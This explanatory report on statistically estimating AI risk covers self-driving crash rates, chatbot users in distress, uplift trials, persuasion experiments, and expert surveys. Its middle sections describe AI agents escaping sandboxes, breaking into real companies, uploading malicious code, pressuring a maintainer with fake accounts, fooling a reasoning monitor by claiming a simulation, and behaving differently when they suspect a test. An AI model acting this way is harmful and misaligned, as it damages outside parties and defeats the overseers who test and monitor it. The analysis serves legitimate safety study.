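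Waymo says deaths are still too rare to compare separately, and includes them in the row for serious injuries. As a rough calculation, if human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over Waymo's 271 million miles, and would have none about 7 percent of the time by chance. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower, Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, 470 million with one, or 630 million with two. At its spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, it would take nearly two more years to reach 630 million.

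The results for single cities show the same problem. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and reports all three as 100 percent below the human rate. But the evidence is stronger in some cities than in others, because the upper limit on a rate after no cases in *n* trials is about 3/*n*. In Los Angeles, with 67 million miles, the limit is 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin the limit is 0.14, close to the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, with fewer than 9 million miles, the limit is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so Waymo's cars could be worse than human drivers there and still have this record.

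### Distress among chatbot users

Chatbot companies also know exactly how much their products are used, but they have a much harder time recognizing a harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which makes it possible to convert the share into a number of people.

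| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. A yearly total could be larger, but a weekly share isn't enough to calculate it. The number of people showing signs of suicidal intent over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

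To get these shares, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of sign, had outside clinicians review them, and searched conversations for matches. It warned that searching for something so rare means accepting some false alarms. In an invented example, suppose one user in 2,000 is planning suicide in a given week, and the system detects 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Among a million users, it would flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The measured share would be 0.14 percent, close to OpenAI's figure, but the true share would be 0.05 percent. In its post, OpenAI gives no error rates for its system and says its estimates may change materially.

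Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some were already in distress when they opened it. A suicide hotline would find suicidal thoughts in a far larger share of its callers, but that would not mean the hotline causes them. Estimating the harm requires a baseline for how many users would have been distressed without ChatGPT, which is missing here, as it is in the lawsuits over suicides.

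Emotional attachment is a partial exception, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But whether the attachment is harmful still depends on what the user would have done otherwise, since it may replace time with friends for some users and evenings alone for others.

OpenAI's figures on the quality of ChatGPT's replies come closer to measuring harm. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of inadequate replies by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and by about 80 percent in those showing emotional reliance. These are relative changes, so they don't show how many inadequate replies remained. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77 to 91 percent. The remaining 9 percent can't be multiplied by 1.2 million users to estimate how many suicidal people ChatGPT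 fails each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. Clinicians also disagreed about which replies were bad, with agreement ranging from 71 to 77 percent.

A single survey can't show a trend. OpenAI has released newer models since October 2025, and it cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable because its definitions and methods would change. If the measured share of users with signs of psychosis doubled, it could mean that more people were ill, more ill people were using ChatGPT, or OpenAI had become better at detecting the signs.

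### Security incidents logged by AI companies

AI agents leave detailed logs of everything they do. Mills reported in *Scoop* (September 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Agents had bypassed safeguards, escaped from sealed test environments, hijacked websites and tried to evade monitoring. The number came from unnamed sources, and the companies had published nothing comparable. Ten days earlier, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) had described a far smaller official disclosure.

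Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The incidents included failed attempts, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. A few affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

Calculating a rate from these incidents requires the total number of runs, which is missing. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be 2 percent for a million runs and one in 25,000 for 500 million. Even an accurate total would combine very different kinds of use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of one set of runs, but Anthropic had made the task impossible to solve without escaping. To estimate risk, the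 companies would have to report incidents and runs separately for ordinary work, routine tests and deliberate provocation, and say how many incidents reached outside systems.

OpenAI came closer to a usable rate by monitoring its own coding agents. The monitoring system covered tens of millions of tasks over five months, IT Brief UK reported in March 2026. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the agents, and no real conversation reached the highest alert level. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, there was about one moderate alert per 30,000 tasks. The system also caught every case that employees had reported separately, which suggests it misses little, although employees tend to report what is easy to notice.

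It isn't always clear what counts as one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that examined the records, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. This could be logged as one incident, 700 or 70,000. The agents also influenced each other, so their failures were not independent, and an estimate that treats each agent as a separate trial will make a mass failure look almost impossible.

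After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three intrusions into real companies' systems, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. In each case, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

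| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of software | Fifteen systems ran the code, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems |
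| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the others |

The first two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, which might never have been recorded without Anthropic's search. The first search missed a whole set of test runs with internet access, including the January 2026 run that contained the fourth intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious.

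Anthropic's first review found six intruding runs in 141,006, or one in about 23,500, while its wider search found seven in 481 million, or one in about 69 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the wider search included many tasks that gave the model no reason to attack anything. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the model was told to break into something and the connection was open by mistake. In Anthropic's simulation of this kind of situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30 percent of the time. How often the behavior happens in future will therefore depend largely on how often such situations arise.

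Luck also affected the outcomes. When Anthropic reran the internal research model from points in its intrusion, the model continued the attack in most reruns. The fact that it stopped in the original run should therefore not count as strong evidence that it was safer than the other models.

Anthropic also changed its view of the causes. In July it called the intrusions closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It then raised its rating of misalignment risk, and by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anyone counting incidents by cause would have had to reclassify the intrusions.

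Outsiders can check such a judgement only if the company keeps and shares the relevant records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports draw on logs of the agent's actions, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. It also recommends that developers keep further records for investigators, because public databases leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, broad access to its transcripts and staff. METR also keeps a public list of cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It selected some of them because they were interesting, so the list is useful for studying how agents misbehave but does not show how often they do.

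### What a clean record rules out

For the worst outcomes, there may be no events to count. Suppose general-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for four years and have caused no catastrophe. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/*T*. After four years without a catastrophe, the limit is 0.75 a year, a rate that would give any single year a 53 percent chance of at least one.

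Four years without a catastrophe rule out very little. It would take 300 such years to lower the limit to one catastrophe per century. The limit is only an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower. The chance of four years without a catastrophe at various rates shows how little the record helps to choose between those rates.

| True rate per year | Chance of four clean years |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5% |
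| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% |

Four years without an incident are likely whether the annual risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Such a record therefore gives holders of either estimate almost no reason to revise it, even though the expected harm differs tenfold between the two.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, so it fails if people use AI more each year. Suppose use quadruples annually, a little slower than the growth in Trout and colleagues' usage index from 2023 to 2025. If the first year had one unit of use, the first four years had 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 units, and the upper limit is 3/85 catastrophes per unit. The fifth year would have 256 units, so four years without a catastrophe would be compatible with up to nine catastrophes in the fifth, compared with 0.75 if use and risk had stayed level.

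The systems also change. Before July 2026, OpenAI could cite tens of millions of coding tasks without an alert at the highest level. For 30 million tasks, the upper limit on the rate of such alerts would have been one per 10 million. That limit may well have been correct for those agents doing that work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing different work and included an unreleased model. Waymo's figures have the same weakness because they combine many versions of its software. Waymo tests each new version before release instead of relying on the record of older ones.

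A record of safe operation can quickly lose its value when the software changes, as the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital shows. Srivastava and Sah recount how the firm installed new software in August 2012 that reactivated old code by mistake. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

Srivastava and Sah use the case to illustrate a version of the expected-harm formula in which the first term is the probability that an automated system fails. From the $440 million loss, they infer a failure probability of about 98 percent per software release. They treat the loss on one disastrous day as the average over all releases. A real estimate would require knowing how many other releases went well.

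The formula is still useful for agents because companies have recorded many failures, though few have caused harm. But the failures alone don't lower the upper limit on the rate of catastrophes. If a company logs 20,000 failures in a year and none leads to a catastrophe, the upper limit on the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe is 3/20,000. Multiplying that by 20,000 failures a year gives a limit of three catastrophes a year, the same limit the company would get from knowing only that the year had no catastrophes.

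To do better, the company needs separate evidence about how often its safeguards stop a failure from spreading. Anthropic looked at whether its own safeguards would have stopped the first three intrusions. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the controls in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the monitor accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. But three cases are a very small sample. Even if they were typical, a filter that stopped all three could fail up to 63 percent of the time, at the same 95 percent confidence.

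## Experiments and tests on current models

Incident records and usage logs rarely show what would have happened without AI. Experiments can, because the researchers decide who gets to use the model. If they assign people at random, the groups differ only by chance in skill, effort and everything else, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the model. But experiments are less realistic, because the participants are paid volunteers rather than criminals, and their tasks are substitutes for ones that would be unethical to let them do.

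### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, one group does a task with an AI model and another does the same task with only the tools people already use, usually a search engine. Graders score the results without knowing who had the model. The difference between the average scores is the uplift.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon of whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned with a model and one without. A third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, to test whether the model also improves existing plans. No group revised its plans without the model, so the second day of work may explain some of the improvement. Graders sometimes rated the instructions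 in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. Expert-level output is therefore not enough to show uplift, because people with a search engine may do almost as well.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. The developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing open model, Kimi K3, in a small trial on planning work with a dangerous virus. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. This design can test whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but it can't show how much all models together have added. If five successive models each raised the success rate by 20 percent over the previous one, each release would look minor, but the total increase would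 be about 150 percent.

### Novices and biology

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that model the production of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

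Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group, who worked without models. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

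After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 86 percent probability that the models helped at all. People with models also got further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. But heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task where the researchers checked this, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

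*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks than the laboratory study did. Its 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight test sets, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the laboratory study's interval, although the two studies used several of the same models. The computer study was less carefully controlled. Ten people answered all the written questions, switching between the two conditions in a fixed order, and most of the other 47 did a single coding task each. Even so, an effect this large is hard to attribute to the design alone. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

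Laboratory work takes manual skill that a chatbot can't teach, but Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this explains only part of the difference. They read the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, concentrating on one task that began with a choice of materials. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41 percent. The 29 were probably more able than the rest, who might have failed even with a workable plan. But the models had given bad advice at the planning stage, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

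The laboratory result is weak evidence that current models are harmless, because it comes from beginners using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating it as a worst case.

### Political persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study than weapons because researchers can measure the outcome directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model trying to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved the average rating by 11.8 points on the 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect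 remained after a month.

Tailoring the AI's arguments to each listener, which many people worry about, added only 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6). Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked better, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Extra training raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the leading commercial models, so a campaign would not need a leading developer's cooperation.

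Comparing AI persuasion with no conversation overstates the uplift for a campaign that would otherwise use human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with human experts, including elite debaters, four of them world champions, and reports that AI was more persuasive. Beyond changes in opinion, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior.

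In these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot with the usual features, and 3,160 people used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

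| Effect, with 95% interval | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect on attitudes that the covert conversations had. Missed exposure to the covert argument explains only a factor of two of that difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never came across the argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to talk about economics. Among those who encountered it because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation that mentioned basic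 income, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing exaggerates the contrast a little, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as quickly as the one in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the covert effect. A company could instruct its chatbot to push harder, but users rated even this restrained version as more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

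A small effect per person can still matter when many people use a chatbot. Among 50 million users, one percentage point is 500,000 people. But the interval runs from 800,000 people moving in the opposite direction to 1.85 million moving in the expected one, so the experiment can't rule out no effect or an effect large enough to decide a close election. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, where people's views are firmer.

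### Staged tests of how models behave

Other experiments test the models instead of their users, by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and counting how often it does. In November 2026, Anthropic reported results from tests in which it had deliberately weakened a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Its new model Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

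Such figures are most useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is too large to be noise in a test of any reasonable size. The gap between 3.1 and 3.3 percent would be two cases in a thousand scenarios, which is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5.

Anthropic chose the scenarios, so the 3.1 percent rate does not apply to ordinary use. If one real task in 10,000 offered a similar way out of the sandbox, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would use outside credentials or files in about three tasks per million. If one task in 100 offered a way out, the figure would be 310 per million. Anthropic could also halve the test rate without changing the model by adding an equal number of harmless scenarios.

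The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of those runs, or 21 percent (95 percent interval, roughly 11 to 35 percent). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports only four incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, which included many tests unrelated to hacking.

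A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in a few situations or spread across many. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's consistency separately from its average success. They ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)² for it, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. The agent's consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

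Two hypothetical agents each succeed in 80 percent of runs. Agent A always completes the same four-fifths of its tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. Agent B has an 80 percent chance of completing each task, so its consistency is 0.36. Someone who has seen agent A do a job once can rely on it to do the job again, but agent B has an 89 percent chance of failing at least once if it repeats a job ten times. Similarly, Anthropic's 3.1 percent could come from a few scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 nearly always leaves the sandbox or from many in which it occasionally does. Testers would quickly find a failure that is nearly certain, but they could easily miss an occasional one.

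Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover the models that have replaced them.

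Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, and a severe violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, so an agent that commits minor violations in 4 percent of tasks scores the same as one that commits severe ones in 1 percent. They credit this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who preferred to keep probability and consequence separate.

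### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption has become harder to defend because models increasingly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended.

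Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measures something narrower. For each transcript of its behavior tests, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema argues that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

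Without that estimate, a low rate in tests is compatible with a wide range of rates when the model does not suspect a test. Suppose that AISI's 96 percent also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test. In a thousand scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would then have suspected a test in 960 and left the sandbox in 31. Its rate in the 40 scenarios where it suspected nothing could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 31 were among them, to 78 percent, if all were. Anthropic could narrow this range by reporting separate results for scenarios in which the model did and did not suspect a test. However, 40 scenarios is a small sample, and the scenarios that fool a model may differ from the others in ways besides realism.

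Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's hacking exercise and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. If a model attacks only because it thinks nobody is real, a test will overstate how often it attacks people it knows to be real. But Mythos 5 also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behavior as evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since the people in AISI's test were real and the model's mistaken belief did not protect them.

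Good behavior in tests should be interpreted more cautiously. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models have done better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains much of it, the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in Anthropic's sandbox would overstate how much safer the models have become in real use.

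### From a test result to a risk

A capability or a rate measured in a test becomes a risk only if someone is willing to act, has the opportunity, and can do damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces the steps for biological weapons, from a model's knowledge to the release of a weapon and the resulting deaths. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left out several of these steps. They provided a stocked laboratory and paid people to attend, while an attacker would have to find the materials, set up the laboratory and avoid the police.

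The number of groups that attempt a biological attack can matter more than how much AI helps each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group a year makes an attempt and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 applied to the whole attempt, AI would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 1 to 1.42 per thousand years. If AI also encouraged a second group to try each year, with the same chance of success, the number would be 2.84. With only one group a year, it would be 2.62 even at the top of the trial's interval.

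For a misbehaving model, the actor is the model itself, and the opportunity is a gap in its containment. Both were present in AISI's exercise with Mythos 5, though AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. The 21 percent rate doesn't measure how likely the next such attempt is to succeed or how much harm it would do. Experiments can test defenses and measure some of the damage, but they can't show how many people will attempt an attack next year, so researchers usually have to ask experts to estimate that number.

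## What surveys of experts estimate

Experts' estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which experts researchers survey and how the survey defines the event, so estimates of what looks like the same danger can differ tenfold between two surveys.

### The MIT and Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by September 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and the written reasons help them notice when they have misread a question. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The researchers worked at MIT and the University of Queensland,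 and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study.

Participants needed two years of work on AI risk or three substantial publications. They rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and privacy.

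| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
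| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, averaged across the raters. The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
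|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5 percent. The experts thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. They did not estimate what any particular measure would cost or how well it would work.

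The severity scores are a poor guide to priorities. The top five lie within 0.05 points of one another. Averaging also treats the severity levels as evenly spaced, although each step up multiplies the financial loss by about a hundred or more. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm and a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm both score 3, but the expected loss is at most $100 million for the first and at least $50 billion for the second. The ranking also changes with the question. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 27 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

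### Why the figures are so high

A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. If 18 risks each had that chance and were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for a joint probability and catastrophes would probably be correlated. But the averages still imply at least a 21.5 percent chance of some catastrophe, because that is the average estimate for the most likely one alone.

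The risks overlap a great deal. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, that would count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". It would also count under competition if a company had rushed out the model to beat a rival. The 18 figures therefore shouldn't be combined as if they were independent, but the overlap doesn't explain why each is so high.

The threshold for financial loss probably explains more. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some kinds of harm already exceeded $10 billion every year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate risk estimate, treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, the threshold of a million deaths is about 83 times as high as the financial one. A 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe over five years could therefore mean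 an expected loss of $4.3 billion a year or 43,000 deaths a year, depending on which threshold the experts had in mind.

It is also unclear whether the loss had to come from a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as an event, but the severity scale doesn't require a single event. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, slightly less than the total losses from internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025. At least one expert seems to have added up losses this way, writing that mitigations would struggle to keep the damage from discrimination under $20 billion a year.

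A few high answers may have raised the averages. If 34 of 40 experts say 2 percent and the other six say 70 percent, the mean is 12.2 percent and the median is 2 percent. Real answers can vary nearly as much. When six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of an AI calamity, their answers ranged from 1 to 40 percent, with a mean of 17 percent and a median of 13 percent. The group published 9.7 percent, using a geometric average, which gives high answers less weight. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. A funder shouldn't ignore a well-informed minority, but anyone who sees only the mean may think the experts agree.

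The answer format may have raised the lowest figures. People who have to divide points among boxes tend to put some in every box, a habit psychologists call partition dependence. That would help explain why experts gave even exposure to toxic content more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place. One of the experts who explained their ratings considered such a catastrophe unlikely within five years.

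People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Specialists rated only their own fields, which they may have chosen because those fields worried them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

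The figures cover more than present-day risk because the experts could include models that nobody had built yet. One expert based a prediction of serious harm on models that might do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work on their own by 2030. The survey also set no baseline for measuring harm. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from AI or only the difference from a world without it, and others may have made different choices without saying so.

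### Narrower questions from the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asks about more specific events and usually reports medians. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, to compare their forecasts with those of experts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has answered new questions about once a month since 2025. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026.

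The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies a probability of roughly 15 percent by 2031.

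This estimate should be higher than the corresponding figure in the Delphi study, because 50 deaths are enough to qualify and the financial threshold is the same, but it is lower than the Delphi experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities alone. The two surveys could both be right, because the Delphi scale included harms such as the collapse of democracy, and perhaps losses that accumulate over years. Still, the comparison makes it hard to read the Delphi figures as forecasts of mass death.

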